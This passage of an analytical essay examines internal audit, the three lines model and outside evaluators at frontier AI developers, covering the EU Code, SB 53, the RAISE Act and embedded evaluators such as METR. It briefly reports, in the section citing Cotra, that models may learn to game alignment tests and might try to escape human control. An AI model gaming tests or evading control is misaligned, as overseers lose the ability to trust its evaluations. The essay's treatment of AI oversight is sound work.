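The IIA's July 2026 revision reopened the argument about blurred lines. Protecht objects that the revision calls internal audit the integrator of assurance in one passage but later says only that it "may facilitate" the work. Protecht's reviewer, who once mapped a company's assurance work while in a second-line job, thinks the risk department is better placed to integrate assurance because it works more closely with the business. The IIA also lets auditors run workshops where managers identify risks, a job risk departments already do, provided that the auditors don't own those risks.

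The Society for Corporate Governance had raised a similar worry about the draft, which described auditors coordinating risk areas or carrying out monitoring. It warned that these arrangements could confuse people about their roles and leave auditors reviewing their own work, and asked the IIA not to present them as the normal structure.

In its August newsletter, the IIA replied that independence does not require isolation. It cited a survey in which 80% of audit and risk professionals said no shared responsibility threatened internal audit's independence. That is weak evidence, because McLinko would probably have given the same answer. The IIA is more convincing when it says that separate departments can miss a risk that spans several of them, as happened at Wells Fargo, where investigators, lawyers, human resources and auditors each knew part of the problem.

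Wells Fargo would have benefited from sharing information across the three lines, but perhaps not from sharing tasks. Its auditors spent part of these years monitoring the Community Bank, much as a risk department would, instead of running tests that only they were independent enough to carry out. Protecht suggests a clearer division, in which the first line makes decisions, the second improves them, and the third gives assurance on how the company makes them. An AI developer with three auditors should probably follow this division strictly, because risk management would take up time they need for audits.

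### What banks have and AI developers lack

Banks operate the model under conditions that AI developers mostly don't share:

| Condition | Large American bank | Frontier AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Examiners inspect the audit department and can demand changes | No supervisor seems to review internal audit in this way |
| Standards | The regulator publishes detailed rules for auditors, which draw on the IIA's | Companies still disagree about good safety practice |
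| Data on losses | Many defaults, complaints and frauds to count | Many small misuses, but no record of catastrophes |
| Profession | Large audit departments and an established career | Few people who know both auditing and frontier AI |

Regulatory supervision strengthens auditors' position, because an executive can ignore an auditor more easily than a regulator who may impose a consent order, a binding commitment to fix specified problems. Regulators have closed at least thirteen such orders against Wells Fargo since 2019. Settled standards also help, because outsiders can use them to show that an audit was inadequate. The OCC could hold Julian to a published rule that audit plans must cover the bank's highest risks. Without such a rule, an AI developer's auditors could defend a poor plan by saying that nobody knows what a good one looks like.

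The difference in data between banks and AI developers is smaller than it first seems, because a developer can count jailbreaks, classifier failures and crashed tests, just as Wells Fargo could count empty accounts and calls to its ethics line. But loans default every month, so a bank learns fairly soon whether its estimates of ordinary losses were right, while a developer that underestimates the chance of a catastrophe may see nothing wrong until one happens.

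Wells Fargo had every advantage listed in the table, and its auditors still failed. In June 2015 the OCC told the bank to audit sales practices more thoroughly, and four months later its auditors did the opposite. Anyone who argues that the model works because of these advantages therefore has to explain why they were not enough at Wells Fargo.

The conditions are arguably not necessary. The model has spread far beyond banking, and Schuett reports that most listed companies have adopted it. Regulators insist on strict separation of the lines in finance, but other companies adapt them. The consumer goods company Unilever, for example, has local audit teams in its different countries and a corporate audit team above them, according to ICAEW. If such companies can run an audit function without a bank supervisor, an AI developer presumably can too.

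The model's use outside banking shows that it is practical there, but not that it reduces harm, because companies may adopt it to meet the expectations of investors and directors. The better evidence from companies in general is about financial reporting, where even a manufacturer has detailed rules, outside auditors and trained accountants. That experience would help an AI developer's auditors review systems and governance, but would help much less with judging whether a test would detect a dangerous model.

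## What laws and stock exchange rules require of AI developers

Banking regulators made the three lines compulsory for some banks, and regulators could in principle do the same for AI developers, but none has. The EU comes closest, through a voluntary code that most of the large developers have signed. California and New York mainly require companies to publish how they manage risk, and American stock market rules mostly concern companies' financial accounts.

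### How the EU's Code divides responsibility

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Article 55 requires these companies to test their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It does not mention internal audit. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by independent experts, gives the practical detail.

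Commitment 8 of the Code's chapter on safety and security is about who is responsible for what. It splits the management of systemic risk into four responsibilities, which fit the three lines model almost exactly:

| Responsibility | Who should hold it | Place in the three lines model |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another independent body | Board |
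| Ownership | Executives who run research or products, and the managers under them | First line |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer | Second line |
| Assurance | Someone such as a chief audit executive, who informs the board or another independent body | Third line |

The Code is stricter than the IIA about the second line. Since 2020 the IIA has let any organisation blend the first two lines, but under the Code the executive who supports and monitors risk management must not also be responsible for research or product development. A developer that gave this job to its head of research would have to show in some other way that it had met the commitment. The Code is less demanding of small and medium-sized companies.

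The Code requires much less for the third line. A company must make somebody responsible for internal assurance, but it does not have to set up an internal audit department. The Code's list of people who might hold responsibilities includes internal assurance providers only "if available". A company that follows the detailed assignments in the table is presumed to have complied, but even those assignments require only that the head of assurance be supported by "an internal audit function, or equivalent". A board subcommittee with a few reviewers might be enough. Commitment 8 also has no rule on who appoints the head of assurance, who can dismiss them or who sets their pay, although the IIA's idea of independence depends heavily on appointment and dismissal.

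The Code also requires work that would suit internal auditors. At least every 12 months after releasing a model, and sooner if something has gone badly wrong, a signatory must assess whether its safety framework is adequate for the risks and whether the company has followed it. Auditors make a similar distinction between a control's design and its operation. But the Code does not specify who should carry out the assessment, so the team that wrote the framework could review its own work.

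### Resources, access and retaliation in the Code

Measure 8.2 requires signatories to give the people with these responsibilities appropriate staff, money, computing power, and access to information and knowledge. An auditor who has to wait behind the research team for computing power could cite this measure.

It would not settle the argument, though, because the Code sets no minimum and resources need only be "appropriate" for the risk. The Code is also vague about who decides. A company's "management bodies" must oversee the allocation, and the glossary defines a management body as having both an executive and a supervisory function. Elsewhere in Commitment 8, the drafters specify the supervisory function when they mean the board. They don't do so here, so a company could arguably leave the auditors' budget to the chief executive.

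Access to information gets even less detail. It is one item in the list of resources, with no right to unrestricted access and no procedure to follow if, for example, the head of security refuses to release a log.

Under Measure 8.3, signatories should promote a healthy risk culture. One example of such a culture is that the company does not dismiss, demote or otherwise punish people who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true. This gives little protection to an auditor who reports a finding only to the board. Another example, "sufficient independence" for staff who assess risk, is closer to what an auditor needs, but it is an example and not a separate duty.

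EU law offers firmer protection. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act, and the directive covers contractors and reports made within a company. But the directive works through member states' national laws, so it is unclear how much it would help an engineer in San Francisco. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter thought the existing protections were too limited. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they asked the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, to open a dedicated reporting channel. The office now has a confidential Whistleblower Tool, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

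### Who signed, and what happens if they break it

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains Commitment 8. Meta refused to sign. Euronews (2025) reported that its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No Chinese developer is on the list.

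Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act applies to companies whether or not they sign. Meta, which did not sign, must still manage systemic risk and demonstrate by other means that it does. A company that signs could still be found non-compliant, because under the Code's own terms adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

The duties on systemic risk have applied since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents, test models, and order a company to reduce a risk or to restrict or withdraw a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. But the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as the office's first choice, ahead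 of its formal powers. At first, therefore, a developer with weak assurance is more likely to face difficult questions than a fine.

Those questions could still be useful. Signatories must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework, including how they allocate responsibility for risk, while the public may see only a summary. The office should therefore know whether OpenAI or Google has named anyone to provide assurance. Outside raters have had to infer this from published documents. The drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these rules, so the office could plausibly ask each of them who can dismiss its head of assurance.

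### California's SB 53

California's law on frontier AI, known as SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a very large model. Each must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's internal governance practices for making sure it keeps its commitments. A company could describe a committee of executives here instead of an internal audit function.

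The law doesn't require audits. The law firm Steptoe notes that initial proposals would have made third-party audits compulsory. The final version requires large developers to explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but doesn't require them to do so extensively.

SB 53 may still give executives a reason to want internal auditors. It prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following their frameworks, so an executive would be wise to have somebody independent check a statement about compliance before making it. But the company can also lower its legal risk by promising less, which is cheaper.

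Developers must also send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, according to a California Legislature digest of the bill. The Attorney General enforces the law. Amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. This is very little money for a leading developer. Your AI Reference (2026) put Anthropic's revenue in June at an annual rate of $47 billion, or about $1 million every 11 minutes. A European fine of 3% on the same revenue would be about $1.4 billion.

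SB 53 does more for whistleblowers than for auditors. A developer may not punish employees who have safety duties for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. These employees can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, their own managers, or a colleague with similar duties and the authority to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those accused in the report. Luskin (2025) thinks the law falls short on whistleblowing overall, but credits it with protecting internal reports and making companies tell staff about their rights.

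Suppose an internal auditor finds that a company broke the counting rule in its published framework when it released a model. The law probably protects the auditor for reporting this, because their job includes assessing the risk of serious incidents and breaking the framework is a breach of the law. A complaint that management has cut the audit budget would be much harder to bring under the law. A product engineer who noticed the framework breach might not be protected, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

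Amendments to SB 53 removed contractors from its whistleblower protections. This is a problem for co-sourcing, because the person best able to spot a faulty capability test may be an outside specialist without those protections. The specialist's contract should probably let them report directly to the audit committee.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act is not yet in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026, and the amendments take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the new text closely follows California's law in many respects. The amendment bases the definition of a large developer on revenue instead of computing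 power, which will probably narrow the group of developers with additional duties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

The Act appears not to require an internal or external audit, and it appears to have no whistleblower section like the one in California's SB 53. Employees would rely on New York's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. That law also covers independent contractors, so an outside specialist on an audit team may be better protected in New York than under SB 53.

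The more interesting difference is that New York chose its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, as the regulator and gave it broad powers to write and enforce rules. The department already requires the largest companies it supervises to commission independent cybersecurity audits, which internal auditors may carry out if management does not influence their decisions. A similar rule for safety frameworks would be the nearest thing in American law to a compulsory third line for AI. It is uncertain whether the RAISE Act lets the department make such a rule, and a developer would have good reason to contest it.

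### What a stock market listing adds

A company that lists its shares in the United States needs an audit committee of independent directors. Federal rules make this committee responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the outside firm that audits the accounts. The committee can also hire its own advisers at the company's expense, and must let employees complain anonymously about accounting and auditing. A newly listed company needs only one independent committee member at listing, a majority within 90 days and a fully independent committee within a year.

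This gives internal auditors somebody to report to, but the federal rules don't require a company to have internal auditors. The New York Stock Exchange requires its listed companies to have an internal audit function that gives management and the audit committee ongoing assessments of risk management and internal control. The committee must periodically meet the internal auditors separately from management. A company may outsource the function, though not to the firm that audits its accounts, and a newly listed company has a year to set it up.

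Nasdaq has no such requirement. It proposed one in 2013 and withdrew the proposal after companies objected.

This difference between the exchanges matters because the main American developers with listed shares or listed parents have favoured Nasdaq. Anthropic began trading there on 19 November 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have long been listed there too. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026 (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history*) and had been planning a Nasdaq listing. Alibaba has shares on the New York exchange, but foreign companies there may follow their home country's practice on internal audit.

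The only American listing rule that requires internal audit covers almost none of the companies for which Schuett proposed internal audit. The large technology companies seem to have internal auditors anyway, as he found, because a company of that size would struggle to satisfy investors and comply with accounting law without them. Anthropic will probably face the same pressure.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a "controlled company" because its founders' share carries most of the votes on ordinary matters. Nasdaq exempts controlled companies from several rules, including the requirement for a majority of independent directors, but not from its rule on audit committees. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by the company and its stated purpose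 of developing AI responsibly. A director could cite that duty to justify expensive safety audits, but it doesn't require the board to commission any.

### Why financial auditors may never look at a model

American law requires the managers of a listed company to assess its controls over financial reporting every year. At a large company, the outside accounting firm must also give an opinion on those controls. These requirements begin with a newly listed company's second annual report, which for Anthropic probably means early 2028. Until then, work on the accounts alone will keep its finance staff and any internal auditors busy.

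For this purpose, a control matters if its failure could cause a significant error in the accounts. Your AI Reference, citing CNBC's reading of SpaceX's prospectus, reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, or $15 billion a year. A financial auditor would want to examine that contract closely. A test of whether a model could help somebody build a biological weapon costs far less, and misreporting its result would not change any figure in the accounts unless, for instance, the company later had to set aside money for a lawsuit. Auditors who ranked controls by their effect on the accounts would be doing their jobs properly if they put the test near the bottom.

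A prospectus has the same limitation, because its purpose is to tell investors how they might lose money. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little on the risks to everyone else. Mowshowitz likewise found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem. When a newly listed company promises in a prospectus to strengthen internal audit, it usually means the people who check its financial controls. Investors who want to know whether the auditors will review model releases would learn more from the internal audit charter and the audit plan.

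The two kinds of audit overlap where a safety failure would be expensive or a safety claim might mislead investors. The possible European fine is large enough to concern a finance department. If a listed company tells shareholders that it follows its safety framework when it doesn't, the statement could raise a securities law issue. An employee who reports suspected fraud on shareholders has federal protection from retaliation, even if the report goes only to a supervisor. But the same law would not protect an employee who warned about a dangerous model if the company had described the model's risks honestly.

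### The regimes compared

The table covers only what each regime provides for auditors, and "none" means no specific rule.

| Regime | Internal audit | Access to information | Budget | Protection from management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code (voluntary) | Must assign internal assurance; form left open | "Appropriate" access | "Appropriate" staff, money and computing power | Assurance goes to the board or another independent body; non-retaliation is an example of good culture |
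| SB 53 | Not required | None | None | Bars retaliation against safety staff who report serious dangers or breaches |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Apparently not required | None | None | Apparently none beyond general state law |
| New York Stock Exchange | Required within a year of a new listing | None | Audit committee discusses it with the outside auditor | Separate meetings with the audit committee |
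| Nasdaq | Not required | None | None | Federal rules on audit committees and fraud reports, which also apply in New York |

These regimes are weakest on access. If the head of research refused to show an auditor a test log, the auditor would have no clear legal right to see it under any of them. The EU's Code offers the most promising way to fix this, because somebody will eventually have to decide what "appropriate" assurance means. Under the Code, signatories may be able to rely on international standards that cover the same ground. A developer could therefore offer conformance with the IIA's Standards, including their rule on unrestricted access, as evidence that its assurance is appropriate. The AI Office would not have to accept that evidence, but it could ask developers with weaker arrangements to explain why theirs are just as good.

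## Outside reviewers as a check on internal audit

Internal auditors can follow all of the IIA's rules and still report only in private. If they find that a company broke its safety framework, the board can fix the problem or do nothing without anyone outside the company finding out. The company can also announce that its auditors found nothing serious, and the public has no way to tell whether that announcement reflects a sound audit of a careful company or a captured audit of a reckless one.

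For this reason, even advocates of internal audit want outside reviewers too. Schuett calls third-party auditors and supervisory authorities even more independent than internal audit, and Gomez and colleagues expect internal audit to complement external evaluations.

### What insiders and outsiders each do better

Internal auditors stay at the company after a review ends, so they can check that problems are fixed and learn how people really work. Gomez and colleagues think this allows deeper and more continuous assurance than most outside arrangements. They found that the outside work developers commission is mostly security certification and narrow technical questions, such as whether a particular model can hack. Little of it covers how developers use new models internally before release.

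Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why that gap matters. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. But a model can do harm earlier, while the company's own staff are using it. The danger also depends on things that testing the model can't reveal, such as whether the company monitors every copy it runs. Apollo points out that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants companies to let it in as an evaluator, but the timing of the incident supports the argument.

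Outside reviewers can publish what they find and compare companies. A reviewer who has seen test plans from four other companies will notice if one company counts crashed runs as failures while the rest rerun them. An employee who has worked only at that company may think its rule is normal. Outside reviewers also don't depend on the company for promotion, though a firm that wants its contract renewed has a similar reason to be lenient.

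Outside reviewers and internal auditors can improve each other's work. An outsider who visits for a week needs someone to explain which logs exist and where the company keeps them. Internal auditors know this and could hand over a list without going through the team under review.

### Combined assurance

Combined assurance means coordinating everyone who gives the board assurance, inside and outside the company, so that directors can see which areas several people have checked and which nobody has. South Africa's King III code on corporate governance popularised the term in 2009. The IIA now promotes integrated assurance, which is similar but mainly coordinates the company's own functions.

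Suppose an AI developer's board asks who reviewed five important controls in the past year:

| Control | Risk team | Internal audit | Outside evaluator | Outside security firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Safety classifiers | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Security of the weights | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Release decisions | Yes | No | No | No |
| Staff use of unreleased models | No | No | No | No |

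If each review takes ten days from the people who run the control, the testing team lost 30 days. Nobody looked at how staff use unreleased models. Only the risk team, which is part of management, looked at release decisions. Each of the four reviewers may have had a sensible plan, and the directors could have read all four reports without noticing the gap.

The board could move internal audit's two reviews to the last two rows. Every control would then have at least one reviewer from outside management, and nobody would have to do more work.

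A "yes" in the table may mean that the outside evaluator spent three months with the logs or an afternoon with a summary. Before internal audit stops reviewing the capability tests, someone should find out what the evaluator saw. The table would be more useful if it recorded the evidence behind each review and whether that evidence supports limited or reasonable assurance. Some overlap is also worth keeping, because two reviewers will catch more than one if they use separate evidence instead of both relying on the same report from the testing team, which would lead them to miss the same things.

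### The proposal for a fourth line

In a 2015 paper for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, Isabella Arndorfer and Andrea Minto proposed a "four lines of defence" model for financial institutions, with external auditors and supervisors as the fourth line. These two groups would remain outside the company but work directly with internal audit, and all three would regularly exchange information about risks and weak controls. Arndorfer and Minto thought the three lines had failed at some banks because second-line staff lacked independence and skill, and because internal auditors had judged the risks badly.

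If Wells Fargo's internal auditors had needed to send every change in their audit plans to the regulator and the outside accounting firm, someone would probably have asked within weeks why they had dropped sales practices from an audit.

Staff may stop confiding in internal auditors who pass everything to a supervisor. Directors may also start to treat the supervisor as part of the company's own defences, which would recreate the false sense of security that critics say the three lines create. A more basic problem for a frontier AI developer is that the supervisory half of the fourth line hardly exists. The nearest thing to a supervisor is the EU's AI Office, whose enforcement powers are still new.

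### Reviews of compliance with safety frameworks

Some proposals for AI don't need a supervisor. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, a 2025 paper by Homewood and colleagues, proposes that an independent outsider assess whether a company complies with its own safety framework. The reviews could make companies follow their frameworks more reliably and reassure people inside and outside the company. They would also cost money, create security risks and perhaps embarrass the company. The paper sets out options for who conducts the reviews, what the reviewers see, how they judge compliance, what the company discloses, how the findings affect its decisions, and when the reviews take place. It groups these into minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions, so a company could begin cheaply.

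Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance with a framework from the framework's adequacy. Suppose a framework requires stronger safeguards once a model completes half of a set of simulated break-ins, and the company follows this rule exactly. The company would pass a compliance review even if a model that completes a third of the break-ins is already dangerous. Reviewers assessing adequacy would have to judge whether the threshold is in the right place, and experts may reasonably disagree about that.

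Compliance is still the better place for outside reviewers to start, though a company with a vague framework can hardly fail a compliance review. Anthropic and G42 have committed to commissioning such reviews. An internal auditor could do most of the work throughout the year, and the outside reviewer could then check a sample of it.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes that outside auditors with deep access to confidential information verify a company's claims about safety and security and compare its practices with relevant standards. The audits would go beyond compliance and cover the whole organisation, including how it uses models internally, protects its information and makes safety decisions.

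The paper sorts these audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). An AAL-1 audit examines particular systems for a limited time, much as the better outside evaluations already do. At higher levels, the auditor gets more access and takes less on trust. AAL-2 and AAL-3 audits examine progressively more of the organisation. At AAL-4, the auditor continuously verifies the company's claims, using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor.

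Brundage and colleagues think audits of any frontier developer should reach at least AAL-1, and that the most advanced developers should aim for AAL-2 soon. They don't recommend the top levels yet because the technology for them is not ready.

The AALs show how far an audit's conclusion depends on the company's honesty, which auditors' existing distinction between limited and reasonable assurance can hide. If a company hands over 300 of its 1,300 logs, an auditor can study them carefully and never learn about the other 1,000. An internal audit team could help a developer reach a higher AAL by keeping complete records between outside audits, provided the outside auditors test those records before relying on them.

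Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. Companies seldom make structured safety claims that someone could prove false, and there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A model may also do well on an alignment test because it learned in training to game the test.

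This is a serious objection to adequacy reviews, since assurance requires established criteria. It is much weaker against an audit of whether a company ran the tests it promised, or whether thieves could copy the weights. For the harder subjects, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) partly answers the objection. It proposes that developers state specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them in public reports, so that readers could at least argue about a particular claim.

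### Evaluators inside the company

The proposal furthest along in practice is to place outsiders inside the company for months at a time. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models and training processes. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks.

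Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such arrangement, with METR, in October. Six METR staff received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Such a team usually belongs to the second line, whereas internal auditors should be able to see anything they need, including board minutes that a risk team may never read. METR therefore has good access for an outsider, but less than the IIA would want for a third line.

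The evaluators' duties also span more than one line. Checking whether Anthropic keeps its commitments is an auditor's work, while helping to assess a model's alignment is closer to second-line work. If METR does both, somebody else should check the assessments it helped produce.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can demand redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture as examples. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

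These terms mattered in November, when METR published its findings on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers could not check them against that evidence. Internal auditors could read the full version and tell the audit committee whether the company had removed commercial secrets or merely embarrassing facts.

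OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations: METR, Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the access falls short of what Sam Altman pledged in September. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. However, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

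That condition restricts the best evidence of whether people follow the official procedure. An internal auditor who heard the same thing in an interview could report it directly to the board.

Goodfire, by contrast, studies the inner workings of models and will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work. The work may be valuable, but it belongs to the first or second line even though outsiders do it.

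Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and because Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes. The point about staff is fair, since six evaluators for about 5,300 employees is roughly one per 880. Social ties are an even bigger problem for internal auditors, who work for the company and eat lunch with the people they audit. Anthropic's power to withdraw METR's authority is the most serious objection, because an evaluator who can lose access after a harsh report is in much the same position as an auditor whom the chief executive can dismiss.

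### Amodei's proposed law

A law could deal with that weakness. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes federal legislation with five principles, one of which concerns evaluators inside companies. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that every frontier developer would have to give these evaluators "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices and risk controls. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would also test frontier models, and the government could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

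The September essay called for third-party evaluators, which implies that an outside organisation would employ them, as METR does now. Their main protection would be the legal duty, because a company could no longer shut out all evaluators after a bad report. But it might still replace a strict team with a more lenient one when the contract ended, unless the law took that choice away. The evaluators would also need protection as individuals. California's SB 53 would be a poor model for this because its whistleblower rules exclude contractors.

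Critics object that the wider plan is regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had used that phrase about the November proposals. *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026), an article on the conservative site The Patriot Post, raises the question of who would gain most from the rules. Critics on the left had voiced similar suspicions in September. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei was asking everyone to slow down while his company was winning the race.

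Compulsory reviews could favour large companies. Suppose evaluators, testing and paperwork cost each developer $50 million a year. That would be about 0.1% of revenue for Anthropic, at its June revenue rate of $47 billion a year, but 10% for a competitor with annual revenue of $500 million. A limit on the pace of progress could also help the leading company stay in front.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that obeying the federal law should not shield a company from being sued. A company that wanted only a barrier against competitors would probably have asked for the opposite. Amodei also writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. His motives matter less than who writes the details, because a developer that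 helped draft the rules on choosing evaluators could keep the power to choose its own.

### Who pays, appoints and dismisses

The arrangements differ most in how much control the company keeps over the reviewer:

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who appoints | Who can dismiss | Who gets the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Company | Board, with management's advice | Board | Board and management |
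| Third-party compliance review | Usually the company | Company | Company, by not renewing | Company, and the public if it discloses them |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's funders | Anthropic invites METR | Anthropic can end access | Public, with redactions |
| Evaluators under Amodei's proposed law | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled, but the company could not refuse all evaluators | Not settled |
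| Bank supervisor | Regulator, often from fees on banks | Regulator | Regulator | Regulator and bank, mostly in confidence |

A company's internal auditors may be better protected from its chief executive than an outside firm is, because the board has to authorise their removal, while the firm can lose its contract without any vote.

METR avoids one conflict of interest by working without a fee. *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, says that METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees. Its money comes from individuals, charities and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. This independence probably keeps its team small, because donors are unlikely to pay for hundreds of evaluators at every developer.

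The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that companies still run their own safety evaluations or choose the vendors who do. It proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. The body could, for instance, collect $20 million a year from each of five developers and assign the evaluators itself, so that no developer could cut the pay of an evaluator it disliked.

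Government reviewers also face pressure, but from politicians. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the US government's centre for AI safety, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. An evaluator who depends on the government can be slow to criticise a company the government favours.

### Auditing the auditors

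Outsiders can also review the internal auditors, as in the external quality assessment that the IIA requires every five years. An AI developer would need this review more often, because a company that releases a model every month would release about 60 between assessments. The assessment team would also need an AI specialist, because someone who knows only the IIA's Standards could approve a neat audit without noticing that the test it examined was worthless.

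The assessor could trace three finished audits from the final report back through the drafts to the evidence. They could ask for a list of every record that managers refused to supply or supplied late, and compare the audit plan with the company's worst risks. They could also have a separate team repeat the audit of one control without seeing the first result.

Suppose internal audit finds 12 faults in the safety classifiers and the outside team finds 10, with six found by both. Internal audit has then found six of the outside team's 10, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the faults, there are 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20. The two teams together found 16, so about four remain undiscovered. This estimate is probably too low, because both teams tend to find the easy faults.

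The assessor should then search internal audit's working papers for the other four faults the outsiders found. If none appears there, the auditors needed more skill or time. If three appear in early drafts but not in the report to the board, somebody removed them, and the problem is probably independence, which hiring better engineers would not fix.

The assessor could publish a short opinion on whether the audits were sound without describing any of the faults, which would give the public some way to tell a real audit from a captured one. Few companies would volunteer for this, and an assessor chosen by the chief audit executive may also be lenient. But the AI Office can demand documents from developers, so it could ask for the full assessment even if the company never publishes it.
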